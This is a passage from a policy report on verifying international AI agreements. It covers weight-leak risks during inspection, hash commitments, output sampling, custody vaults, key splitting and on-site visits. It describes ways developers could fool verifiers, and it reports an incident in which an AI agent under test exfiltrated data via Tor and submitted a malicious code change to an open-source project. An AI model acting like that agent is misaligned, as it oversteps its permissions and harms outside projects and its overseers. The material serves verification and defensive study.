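Commercial secrets are much smaller than the weights. Developers who publish their weights usually include a file of a few kilobytes that describes the architecture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training systems that run to tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 bytes a line, 20,000 lines come to 800 kilobytes. The entire method for producing the weights could therefore leak under a cap that holds back practically all of the weights themselves.

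Some secrets can get out without anyone copying a file. An engineer can remember an architecture, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that even a breakthrough can leak through an overheard phone call or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including staff who talk too freely. Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

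A very tight output limit would help a little. If examiners could report only their answers to 20 questions with four options each, the report would hold 40 bits, too few to describe an architecture. But they couldn't report an unexpected finding, and they would still remember what they saw.

Limiting what each person sees protects secrets better. The central principle of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is that no single insider should have the complete set of secrets. An inspection team could follow it by having one examiner check the data records and another the architecture, while software combines their figures into a compute estimate. However, nobody on the team would see both sets of records, so a contradiction between them would be easier to miss.

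### What rich outputs reveal

The form of the output matters as well as its size. Much of a model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers, called activations, by a grid of weights. If examiners are allowed to take away both the activations that enter a layer and those that come out, each pair gives them a set of equations about that layer's weights. With enough pairs, they can solve for the weights.

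The size cap still works against a thief who tries to reconstruct weights from activations. A grid of 10,000 by 10,000 has 100 million weights, and solving for all of them takes 10,000 output lists of 10,000 numbers each, so the thief would have to take out as many numbers as there are weights. Even the activations for a single token would take up two megabytes if the reference model had 100 layers that each passed on 10,000 numbers.

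Gradients are larger still. They also depend on the weights and can reveal information about them, but a full set has one number for every weight, so at the same precision it is as large as the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using the difference in size between text and gradients to keep a group of chips from joining a large training run elsewhere. The chips, 128 in the paper's example, would have fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. The group could still send out text, but it couldn't exchange gradients fast enough to take part in the run.

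Rich outputs can leak secrets even under a tight cap on how much data leaves the site, because an examiner can analyze them there and take out only the result. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. For example, a model might score 100,000 possible next tokens but calculate all of those scores from an internal list of 10,000 numbers. The scores can then vary in only 10,000 independent ways, so anyone who collects enough of them can work out the length of the list. The collected scores would fill many megabytes, but the examiner would need to take out only a five-digit number.

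The arithmetic also doesn't cover distillation, because the student model learns from the teacher's outputs and doesn't need its weights. RAND listed distillation among its routes to theft, and its experts agreed that they were very unsure how well AI-specific attacks would work. A megabyte of English text is roughly 250,000 tokens. Any customer can buy far more than that from a model already on sale, so the examination adds almost no risk. If the developer has never released the model, though, even a modest amount of its reasoning could be new to a competitor.

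Checking each program separately is not enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", which combine several permitted operations to smuggle out data, and write that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent them. The compromise suggested earlier is vulnerable to these attacks because it lets examiners freely combine operations from an approved library. The total cap would still protect the weights, but someone from the developer's side would have to check the results for secrets before they were released.

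### A checklist for rating an arrangement

An arrangement should get a separate rating for each of the three losses, because a single score would hide the case where the weights are safe and the training method is not. These steps should be enough for a first rating:

1. List every machine, drive and backup that will hold the weights, and find the lowest security level among them. If a rival state is a likely thief, anything below level 4 is a high risk.
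2. Add up all the data that may leave during the whole examination, by every route, and divide by the size of a four-bit copy. One megabyte gives one 500,000th for the reference model. A result above one thousandth needs a good reason.
3. Check what form the results take. Activations, gradients and token probabilities should stay where the analysis happens.
4. Write down which secrets each examiner will see, whether any one person could reconstruct the training method, and where that person may work afterward.
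5. Match every planned test to a forensic question, and drop tests of capabilities or safeguards that answer none.
6. Name the likely recipients of a leak and ask whether they have the chips and engineers to use it.
7. Estimate the risk of theft if no examination took place, and rate the arrangement by how much it adds.

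## Checking that the weights presented are the right ones

These risks are worth taking only if the examiners get the model the agreement covers. A developer with something to hide could present a smaller model, an older version, or a copy it had trained further to remove traces of a forbidden dataset. It could do so whether the examiners hold the weights, visit them or send programs to them. Source-code review has the same weakness. The reviewers of Huawei's network equipment, for example, had trouble matching the code they read to the product in use.

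The wrong model can also turn up by accident. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. A busy provider may send requests to another variant to balance its load, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of companies that sell access to models.

Under the proposed remedy, the developer first submits a commitment to the weights. The inspecting body then samples outputs from the model in use, and its examiners re-run the same inputs on the presented weights to check whether the outputs match.

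### Lodging the commitment

A commitment is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function reduces the reference model's two terabytes to 32 bytes, and nobody has published a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The developer sends the hash to the inspecting body and keeps the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a home state should have little reason to object. (A short file describing the architecture is easier to guess, and a rival could hash likely versions until one matched. Adding a long random string before hashing prevents this.)

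The weights alone don't determine the outputs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe code that swaps in a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. The commitment should therefore also cover the code that runs the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which develops cryptographic proofs of model outputs, also fixes the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the scaling numbers used with compressed weights, and the rule for choosing the next token.

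Even harmless compression changes a model's hash. A developer that trains a model at 16 bits per weight and serves it at four could therefore deposit a hash of each version, along with the conversion program, so that examiners can repeat the conversion. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a different method, in which the developer commits to the full-precision model and then proves how far the served version's calculations differed from it.

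A hash commitment can only show whether the weights have changed since it was lodged. If the developer alters the model to hide evidence before lodging the hash, the hash will match the altered copy. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes that developers commit to every checkpoint and its training data, which would leave much less room for such alterations.

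### Sampling what the model produces

The developer might lodge one model and use another, so the examiners need outputs from the model in use. If the developer sells access to that model, the examiners can buy it like any other customer. But a developer that recognizes their accounts could give them the lodged model and everyone else a different one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) warns of a similar trick, in which a provider behaves honestly only at temperature zero, the setting where a model always picks its most probable token and checking is easiest.

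Sampling from records is safer than sampling during live operation, when a developer that learned of the choice could change its behavior in response. The developer hashes each prompt and output as the model runs and lodges the hashes. The inspecting body then picks some at random and asks for the originals. The developer must hash everything, or it could leave out the undeclared model's outputs. Cankaya's design addresses this by having monitoring devices on the network cables compute the hashes.

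Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the originals costs around 0.01% as much as running the model. Protecting privacy is harder, since prompts can contain medical records or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days, storing it in the owner's country, or letting large customers keep their own logs.

### Why re-running is not exact

To check a sampled output, the examiner feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the presented weights in one pass and sees whether the weights would have produced the same token at each position, although an honest developer can still fail this test.

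The same weights can give different outputs for the same prompt, partly because the software uses a random number to pick each token from the model's probabilities. Rounding also causes differences, because chips keep a limited number of digits and the result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of addition. For example, 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20 comes to 0 from left to right, but 0.1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects how the chip divides up its sums and therefore the order in which it adds.

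Horace He sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines). The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *LLM-42* (2026) also found that such flips are rare but that the text after them tends to diverge. When Qi, Reviriego and colleagues kept a request the same and changed the others in its batch, the full answers matched only 52.59% of the time (*BlockLock*, 2026).

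Baker and colleagues list six causes and propose a fix for each.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | A different random number gives a different token | Record the seed that generates the numbers and share it |
| Routing by batch | In some mixture-of-experts models, other requests affect which part of the model handles a token | Re-run the whole batch |
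| Order of addition | Different orders round differently | Use integer arithmetic at a fixed precision, which is exact |
| Overflow | A total that exceeds its format stops at the maximum, so order matters again | Let totals wrap around instead |
| Rounding rules | Two systems may round the same division differently | Use the same rules on both |
| Hardware faults | A defect or a cosmic ray changes a bit | Repeat any calculation that shows a large discrepancy |

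Integer arithmetic is the most demanding of these, because developers would have to convert the models they serve. Later work offers alternatives. Horace He rewrote the chip's arithmetic routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26. Qi and colleagues fixed the shape of the batch and got perfect agreement with a delay of less than 1%, but the agreement held only while the hardware and software stayed the same.

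Developers may not need to change anything for an inspecting body to reproduce their models' results exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got results identical to the last bit from unmodified software by matching the chip model, software versions, number format, arithmetic routine, division of the model among chips, and batch size. The exceptions were some routines that convert integer weights back to ordinary numbers and add them in whatever order the chip's cores finish. Baker and colleagues' fix therefore requires integer arithmetic as well as integer weights. Cankaya also reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so examiners might not need the developer's hardware. However, the complete model in that test had four billion weights, and emulating one with a trillion would take far more work.

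### When only approximate matching is possible

If nobody recorded the conditions, examiners must accept approximate matches. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens match when both sides use the same seed. But if each token matched independently 98% of the time, only 13% of honest 100-token answers would match throughout. They therefore score each token by how far it departs from the expected one and average the scores. This almost always revealed four-bit compression within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. With one model, the standard score missed the smallest changes when the honest comparison runs came from different types of chip. Because the scores are averaged across a batch, a few outputs from another model could also go unnoticed.

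The check is even weaker without the seed. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested an audit that uses only text. It simulated providers that answered 10% of 200 requests with a substitute model. The audit detected the main substitutes 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and settings. But in one test with default settings, where the substitute was the previous release from the developer's own platform, the detection rate was zero. A developer trying to fool an inspecting body would probably choose a similarly close substitute.

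Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace re-running and let the developer keep the weights hidden, but they have been slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* proves only a sample of the calculation, and extends the approach to 70 billion weights.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose that 1% of outputs come from an undeclared model and the examiner can recognize every one. Each random sample has a 99% chance of missing them, so the chance that 300 samples catch at least one is:

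1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The number of samples needed to detect an undeclared model is roughly three divided by its share of outputs, so a share of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples. The total number of outputs hardly matters, so 300 samples work as well for a billion outputs as for a million. However, a developer might use the undeclared model for a single military customer that receives one output in a million, and 300 samples would then have a 0.03% chance of including one of that customer's outputs. Sampling separately from each data center and type of customer would help.

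False mismatches make cheating much harder to detect. Suppose 1% of honest outputs also fail to match. An honest developer then has a 95% chance of at least one mismatch in 300 samples, so a single mismatch doesn't prove cheating. If the inspecting body waits for seven mismatches before accusing anyone, it will wrongly accuse an honest developer about 3% of the time. But the cheating developer produces only six mismatches on average, so the chance of catching it drops from 95% to 39%. Getting back to 95% takes about 1,800 samples. If better records cut false mismatches to 0.1%, the inspecting body can lower the threshold to two and catch the cheating developer 84% of the time with the original 300 samples.

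Even a 3% error rate is too high for an accusation between states, because twenty examinations of honest developers would have about an even chance of producing at least one false accusation. The inspecting body should therefore treat an excess of mismatches as a reason to draw a larger sample. Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether cheating or a malfunction caused it, and warns that false positives could cause an agreement to collapse. Honest faults can be large. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Baker and colleagues would start with a request for clarification, move to a focused investigation, and allow more intrusive access only if the question remained unresolved.

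### What a commitment cannot show

A matching hash proves that the developer has presented the file it lodged, but the developer could still have other models. Output sampling can help reveal them, but only if their outputs are in the records. Finding a model on unmonitored chips depends on chip inventories, intelligence and whistleblowers.

A commitment also doesn't show that the declared training history is true. Baker and colleagues split that question into whether the declared procedure produces the weights and whether there is a practical way to fake such a declaration without doing the training. Examiners can test the first by picking two neighboring checkpoints, repeating the training between them, and comparing the result with the later checkpoint. Suppose the run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP has 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. Each segment takes 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 350 hours on one H100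 that achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Repeating one segment is practical, but repeating 300 would take 30% of the original run's compute, so examiners can't sample training as freely as outputs.

Re-running segments also misses some fakes. A developer could submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data, and every segment would reproduce perfectly. The developer could also join pieces of two runs, leaving a discrepancy only at the join, which a random sample of segments would probably miss. Baker and colleagues suggest reviewing the code, requiring a verifiably random starting point and data order, and checking every segment for sudden jumps in the weights. Researchers have tested these defenses in only a few experiments, and a random data order doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data as it trains.

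### Models that nobody has deployed

A company may make heavy internal use of a model that the public can't use, for example to write code or run experiments. Cankaya's design counts this as deployment, and the developer would log and hash those outputs like any others. The logs would be very sensitive because they would show what the company is working on.

If nobody has used the model, there are no outputs to match, but examiners can still tie the weights to a training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating part of the run and comparing the hash of the resulting weights with the hash of the model under examination. The hashes will match only if the last segment of the run reproduces exactly, and training is harder to reproduce than ordinary use. Thinking Machines notes that a common step in calculating weight adjustments runs much faster if the cores add numbers in no fixed order. If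 the segment doesn't reproduce exactly, examiners would have to accept a close match. Repeating the segment also requires the training code, the data and the preceding checkpoint, which reveal far more of the developer's methods than a set of sampled outputs does.

### The custody record

Both sides also need a record of what happened to the evidence, or a mismatch will turn into an argument about who handled the files. Cankaya's two papers supply several of the entries, including signed hashes, the conditions of each run, and a log of who enters a facility and which devices they touch. A full record should contain:

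- the hash of every file, with the hash function, file size, number format and date of lodging
- the parent checkpoint of each model, and the program behind every conversion or compression
- the hashes of all the outputs that were open to sampling, with the time and method of the random draw
- the seed, chip model, software versions, arithmetic routine, division among chips and batch size for each sampled output
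- every machine and drive that held a copy, from its arrival to its deletion, and every person who had access
- every program that the examiners ran and its result, including failed runs and mismatches that they later explained

Each entry should include the hash of the one before it, and both sides should sign it and keep a copy. Removing or altering an entry would then break the chain from that point on. An enclave's attestation could supply the software entries automatically, and a third party could test sealed samples if the two sides disagreed. Either side could gain by steering the random draw. To prevent this, each side could first commit to a secret number, and both would then reveal their numbers, which together would choose the samples so that neither side controls the result.

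## Handing the weights to an international body

Once both sides agree on which file to examine, the inspecting body could take a copy away and study it on its own machines. The proposed procedure below is based on ordinary practice for moving valuable data, and both sides would need to rehearse it before relying on it.

### The transfer, step by step

1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the code that runs them, with a random 256-bit key. For the reference model, the encrypted file is still about two terabytes. The developer hashes it so that guards can check the package at every stop without opening it.
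2. Couriers from both sides carry the encrypted file on a drive in a sealed case. A fast connection would deliver it in half an hour, but the receiving machines would then need a link to the outside.
3. The key travels by another route, in a device that erases itself if someone forces it open. A thief who copies the drive on the way gets nothing readable, but can keep the copy in case somebody breaks the encryption later.
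4. The body's staff load the drive onto machines with no outside connection, decrypt the file and compare its hash with the developer's commitment. The developer's representative watches the comparison, signs the custody record and leaves.
5. The examiners run whatever analysis they choose, with the weights unencrypted in the chips' memory. Findings leave through one machine, where an officer who took no part in the analysis checks them for secrets.
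6. When the case closes, the staff erase everything or keep one encrypted copy for later questions. Erasing means destroying the key, wiping the drives and then shredding them.

In the simplest version, the body alone holds the key after step 4. The encryption then protects the developer from outsiders but not from the body's own staff, and nobody from the developer's side checks what leaves in step 5.

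### What the examiners gain

Custody removes delays, though it allows no new kind of analysis. Examiners who get a surprising result can write a new program and run it the same afternoon without approval. A second team can repeat the whole analysis, and the body can reopen the case if someone later publishes a better test for distillation.

Holding the weights also lets the examiners keep their tests secret from the developer. A developer can usually see which programs run on its own machines, and if it knows the tests, it can prepare its next model for them. For example, shuffling a model's units defeats the simpler version of Zhu and colleagues' descent test.

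Custody also makes it easier to compare two companies' models. The descent test needs both sets of weights. If one developer accuses another of stealing its model, a body that holds both sets can run the test without showing either company the other's weights.

But the body still needs logs and checkpoints to check a compute declaration. If those go into the vault too, the developer loses control of its training method as well as its model.

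### How nuclear and chemical inspectors handle samples

States already let inspectors take sensitive material away. IAEA inspectors collect small amounts of nuclear material and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up traces. The IAEA screens, analyzes and archives the samples at its laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, where some measurements go down to the nanogram. It also sends samples to partner laboratories under a code that hides their origin.

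According to an older count in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, the IAEA's Seibersdorf laboratory analyzed nearly all of the nuclear material but could handle at most 20% of the environmental samples. The partner network, then 25 laboratories in twelve member states and the European Commission, took the rest. The agency enlarged Seibersdorf between 2011 and 2015. *Accomplishing the Mission*, which describes that project, notes that member states run and pay for the partner laboratories and charge the agency a nominal price.

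The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, relies more on cross-checking. Its inspectors divide each sample into eight portions, according to the OPCW. The inspected state keeps one as a reference, the inspectors test two on site, and five are available for analysis off site. At least two independent laboratories carry out any off-site analysis. A company can insist on a "restricted" mode, in which analysts can't compare their readings with general chemical libraries. This protects trade secrets, but the analysts may be unable to identify everything in the sample.

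The OPCW (2003) described a rehearsal in which a team in Singapore split a sample, packed it in an approved container, drove it to the airport and flew it out. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the outside laboratories take regular proficiency tests, and one that fails can lose its designation. They also sign strict confidentiality agreements, and the OPCW doesn't reveal which laboratory worked on which case.

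When the US Senate approved the treaty, it added a condition that no sample collected on American soil may leave the country for analysis. A government that wouldn't export a few grams of chemicals from a factory seems unlikely to be more willing to export a leading AI model.

### Which protections work for files

| Protection for samples | Does it work for weights? |
|---|---|
| The inspected side keeps a reference portion | Yes, and better than for chemicals: the developer keeps the original, and a hash proves that two copies are identical |
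| Laboratories take proficiency tests | Yes: the body can send them models with known histories and count their errors |
| A code hides where the sample came from | No: the architecture usually identifies the developer, and the model may simply give its name |
| Restricted analysis protects trade secrets | Only if the examiners give up their free choice of tests |
| Samples are small and of little use to a thief | No: the sample is the whole product |
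| Samples decay | No: a file stays usable for as long as someone keeps it |
| Several laboratories check each other's results | Yes, but each one may need a complete copy |

The last row is the most awkward because a portion of a chemical sample is only an eighth of it, whereas a copy of a file is the whole file. If each laboratory has a 2% chance of losing its copy, using three laboratories raises the chance of at least one loss to 5.9%. Separate teams could instead work in the same vault, but they would share its equipment and any fault in it.

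Another option is to give three laboratories a third of the model's layers each, with a separate hash for each layer. Each laboratory could test its layers for descent from another model or for later changes. A thief would have to rob all three to get a working model. However, no laboratory could run the model to check it against sampled outputs.

### The record of compromise

In April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, traveled to The Hague on diplomatic passports to break into the OPCW's computers over Wi-Fi. They parked a rental car with their equipment in the trunk next to the OPCW's property, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence*. The release announced an indictment, so these are allegations, but the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*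 also attributes the operation to the GRU. It reports that Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation on April 13 with British help.

The officers had planned to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, where an OPCW partner laboratory was analyzing the chemical agent that Britain had linked to the poisoning of a former GRU officer. A network of laboratories therefore gives an attacker more targets.

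The Department of Justice describes the same method in attacks on anti-doping officials. When remote hacking failed, GRU teams followed the officials to Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne and broke into the Wi-Fi they were using. A front group later published private or medical information about roughly 250 athletes, after altering some of the documents. Attackers could do the same to an inspecting body, mixing forged findings with real ones. A custody record signed by both sides would help the body show which findings are real.

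The IAEA had a smaller and more embarrassing breach in 2012, when a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 scientists who had worked with the agency. DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) quoted an IAEA spokesperson as saying that the information came from an old server the agency had shut down some time before. *IAEA Hacking* (2012), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, reported that nobody had wiped the server. The agency's head was confident that the group had taken no sensitive inspection data. The group then released what it called confidential documents and satellite images, which nobody could immediately authenticate, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*.

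The most serious case involved a member state that was supposed to be helping the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) search Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that for nearly three years the United States listened intermittently to the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's security forces, using equipment that the inspectors had secretly installed. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial receivers, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. American officials said the intelligence was a by-product of the search for weapons (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

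That defense doesn't apply to a separate operation revealed that March. American technicians who installed and ran UNSCOM's monitoring equipment had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM didn't know, and the intercepts had nothing to do with its mandate, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. CBS News reported that the technicians got the opportunity when UNSCOM changed its video monitoring of distant sites. The White House and State Department declined to comment. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports of early 1999 may have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

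These incidents show that states will go to great lengths to infiltrate an inspecting body. They can't be used to estimate a rate of theft, because successful spying goes undetected and nobody stole a sample in any of them. The Iraqi case is the most worrying for weights, because few people know how to run a trillion-weight model on a large cluster, and many of those who do come from the countries with the most to gain from a copy. If member states lend the body its engineers, as the United States lent technicians to UNSCOM, some of those engineers may also be working for their own governments.

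### What the facility would cost

The machines are fairly cheap. A server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the reference model needs at least two servers, which leave 256 gigabytes for working memory. The sixteen chips would cost $640,000 at an assumed $40,000 each. Checking whether two models are related by descent needs even less hardware, because ordinary computers can read the files from disk one layer at a time.

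Repeating part of a training run needs much more hardware. With a common training method, the machines must hold about 16 bytes per weight, which cover the weight itself, its gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages. The reference model would need 16 terabytes, which takes 15 servers and costs about $4.8 million at the same price. The training segment described earlier, which needs 350 hours on one chip, would take about three hours on the 120 chips in these servers if each chip ran at the same speed.

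The body might also need the same make of chip as the developer to match outputs exactly. Otherwise, it would have to accept approximate matches or emulate the original chips, which would be slow.

Staff would soon cost more than the hardware. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes about ten employees, who would cost $800,000 a year at $80,000 each. A dozen engineers would add $6 million a year at $500,000 each, the lower end of senior industry pay. At the top of the range for nuclear and chemical inspectors, they would cost under $1.6 million, but the body would have trouble hiring or keeping them. The agreement's members can easily afford either. If they tried to save money by running and paying for the laboratories themselves, as IAEA members do, the problem of divided loyalty would return.

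### How secure it would have to be

An international body that holds several developers' models is a more attractive target than any one of those developers. An attacker who would spend $10 million to break into one company might spend far more to get five models at once. The body therefore needs stronger security than the companies it inspects. It should meet at least level 4 on RAND's security scale, and level 5 if the most capable states are likely to try to steal the weights. The body would also be wise to hold only one model at a time.

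A recent British incident suggests how hard this would be. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models, sometimes with their safety filters turned off. On July 28, 2026, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The institute reported that staff began reviewing the AI agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. They stopped all related evaluations.

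The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) describes the repairs made after the incident. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. The National Cyber Security Centre helped. Two months after the incident, the institute had finished a first phase of the work and could resume most of its evaluations.

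The incident wasn't a theft of weights, and the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools. A forensic vault doesn't need internet access. But the examiners will probably use AI agents to write and run their analysis, and any agent that can read the weights is another insider risk. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to contain agents. It recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and emergency shutdown drills.

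Even a response as quick as the institute's might not prevent theft, because an attacker could send out a compressed copy of the weights over a fast connection in under seven minutes. The vault would need a physical limit on outgoing data and staff to maintain it for years. A new international body would have to build all this without a national security agency of its own. Level 5 isn't yet achievable, so no body founded today could protect a leading unreleased model from a top cyber power that badly wanted it.

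### Splitting the key

One proposed repair is to divide the key so that nobody can unlock the file alone. The usual method treats the key as a number, s, and hides it in a curve:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Here a and b are random numbers. Each holder gets one point on the curve. Any three points are enough to calculate the curve and s, its value at x = 0, but two points give no information about s. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, which makes the secrecy exact. The five holders might be the home state, a rival state, the host state, the inspecting body and a fifth country.

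If each holder has an independent 10% chance of losing its share to a thief, the chance that a thief gets three is 0.9%. Requiring all five shares would cut this to 0.001%, but it would let any one holder block the examination. If each had a 10% chance of refusing, the file would stay locked 41% of the time. Refusal is a realistic danger. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the US-Russian commission that oversaw the New START nuclear treaty, which decided everything by consensus. By January 2023, according to the US State Department, Russia had not met for a session since October 2021.

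A more basic limit of split keys is that they protect the file only while it is locked. During the analysis the weights are unencrypted in memory, and a cluster administrator could copy them without any key. Unlocking the file only during working hours would not prevent this, because the administrator is at work then too. Giving the developer a key share that is required to unlock the file would protect it better, but the developer could then interrupt the examination, and preventing interruptions is one of the main reasons to take custody.

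### A neutral host state

Putting the vault in a neutral country would stop a rival government from seizing the machines or ordering the staff to open them. Harack and colleagues include a neutral site among their options for a data center that both sides check. An agreement with the host country could also make the building and its files immune from local searches.

Legal immunity doesn't keep spies out, so the body would depend on the host to do that. After the 2018 operation, the OPCW (2018) said that the Netherlands, as host country, was responsible for protecting its headquarters. The Dutch did this well, but an intelligence service that can catch four foreign officers in a parked car could probably also bug the building. A small country without such a service might not have noticed the car. A state that is neutral in wars may also still want a leading AI model. Guards from several rival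 countries would make secret entry by the host harder, as would a second perimeter around the vault that the host cannot enter alone. Sending the weights abroad may also require an export license from the home state.

### Copies with a time limit

A file can't expire by itself, so a time limit is a promise to delete it. Destroying the encryption key is the most reliable way to keep that promise. If the drives only ever held the encrypted file, it becomes unreadable once every copy of the key is gone, even if nobody wipes the drives. This would have prevented a loss like the IAEA's in 2012, but it doesn't affect any copy that someone made while the file was decrypted.

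A deadline still reduces the risk of theft by outsiders. If the vault has a 10% chance of being robbed in a year, and the risk is steady, the chance of a robbery during a 28-day stay is about 0.8%. The drawback is that examiners can't go back to the file afterwards. The developer could keep the original and supply it again on request, using the old hash to prove it is the same file, but only if the developer's home state still cooperates.

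States sometimes withdraw from agreements. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, cites the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 as a sign of how much agreements depend on political leadership. Allowing a withdrawing state to have the keys to its models destroyed would also allow it to destroy evidence of its own cheating, but refusing may leave its rivals with access to a vault that contains its best models. A reasonable compromise would be to keep one encrypted copy of any disputed file for a fixed period, with the key split among the five holders, and to destroy all other keys when each examination ends.

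The members could also wait to ask for a model until it is less valuable. At the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, matching a two-year-old model takes about an eighth of the compute originally needed to train it, so a thief saves much less by stealing it. Late findings can still deter, and the old weights would help in newer cases where the model is a possible ancestor.

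## Analyzing the weights on site or in a jointly guarded cluster

Examining the weights on site avoids storing a second copy abroad, but the examiners have to work in a facility they don't control. How much they can learn depends on the rules of the visit. No treaty sets such rules for AI models, so the procedure below adapts the rules for chemical and nuclear inspections.

### Arranging the visit

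Inspectors usually want short notice so that the inspected side has no time to remove evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state gets at least 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team arrives in the country, then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which widens its inspectors' access, sets the notice at 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. Short notice matters less for weights if the developer has already lodged a cryptographic commitment to them, but the developer could still rewrite logs it never hashed or delete an incriminating checkpoint.

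An examination could therefore begin with a brief visit at 24 hours' notice. Two inspectors would watch the developer's staff copy the weights, the logs and a selection of checkpoints onto drives, hash the copies, and lock the drives in a sealed cabinet on site. Hashing the reference model takes about 17 minutes at two gigabytes per second. The full team could arrive a week later, once both sides had prepared the room.

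The team would bring its analysis programs on a drive that then stays on site permanently. The chemical weapons rules let the inspected state check the inspectors' equipment against an approved list, and the developer's security staff could do the same with software. Examiners would also want AI agents to write much of their code, but they could not reach commercial services from a room without an outside connection. If they used the developer's own model, the model under investigation, or one closely related to it, would be writing the tests. The team would do better to bring a model with downloadable weights and a server to run it on.

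The room needs no windows or outside network connection. The weights could enter through a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for protecting models against the most capable states, combines such diodes with strict partitions between parts of the system. Everyone who enters would leave phones, watches and laptops in a locker outside.

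Baker and colleagues note that nuclear arms inspectors have worked for decades alongside escorts from the inspected side. Escorts for an AI examination would have to be engineers, since a guard couldn't tell whether an on-screen chart shows a harmless similarity score or the layout of the model. The examiners would also need a second room where they could talk without escorts or any of the developer's equipment present.

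When the analysis ends, only the report leaves the site, and it must stay within the output limit. A representative of the developer reads it first and may ask to have a secret removed. If the examiners think the deletion would hide a violation, both sides could seal the disputed pages and keep them on site until a dispute panel rules.

Negotiators should settle these details early. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, so a compromise on the number would not have been enough.

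### Preferred, but not yet feasible

Tlaie and Farrell call on-site work the preferred format for evaluations that go deeper than black-box access. It lets examiners study the model's internals while the weights stay behind the developer's own defenses. But they judge it not yet feasible between countries, because AI has no authority like the IAEA with a right to enter sites, states guard their sovereignty, and governments fear that inspectors would spy. Tlaie and Farrell suggest voluntary on-site evaluations in the meantime.

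A treaty could create the authority, and a state that signed it would have accepted some loss of sovereignty, but it would still fear espionage when the inspectors arrived. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, states have two reasons besides protecting trade secrets to keep outsiders out of dual-use biology laboratories: illicit work is hard to tell from legitimate research, and staff can quickly clean up its traces. Both reasons also apply to AI developers.

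Voluntary visits would be useful for rehearsing the procedure and finding out how long it takes. They are weak evidence of compliance, though, because a developer that had broken the rules could decline a visit.

### Managed access

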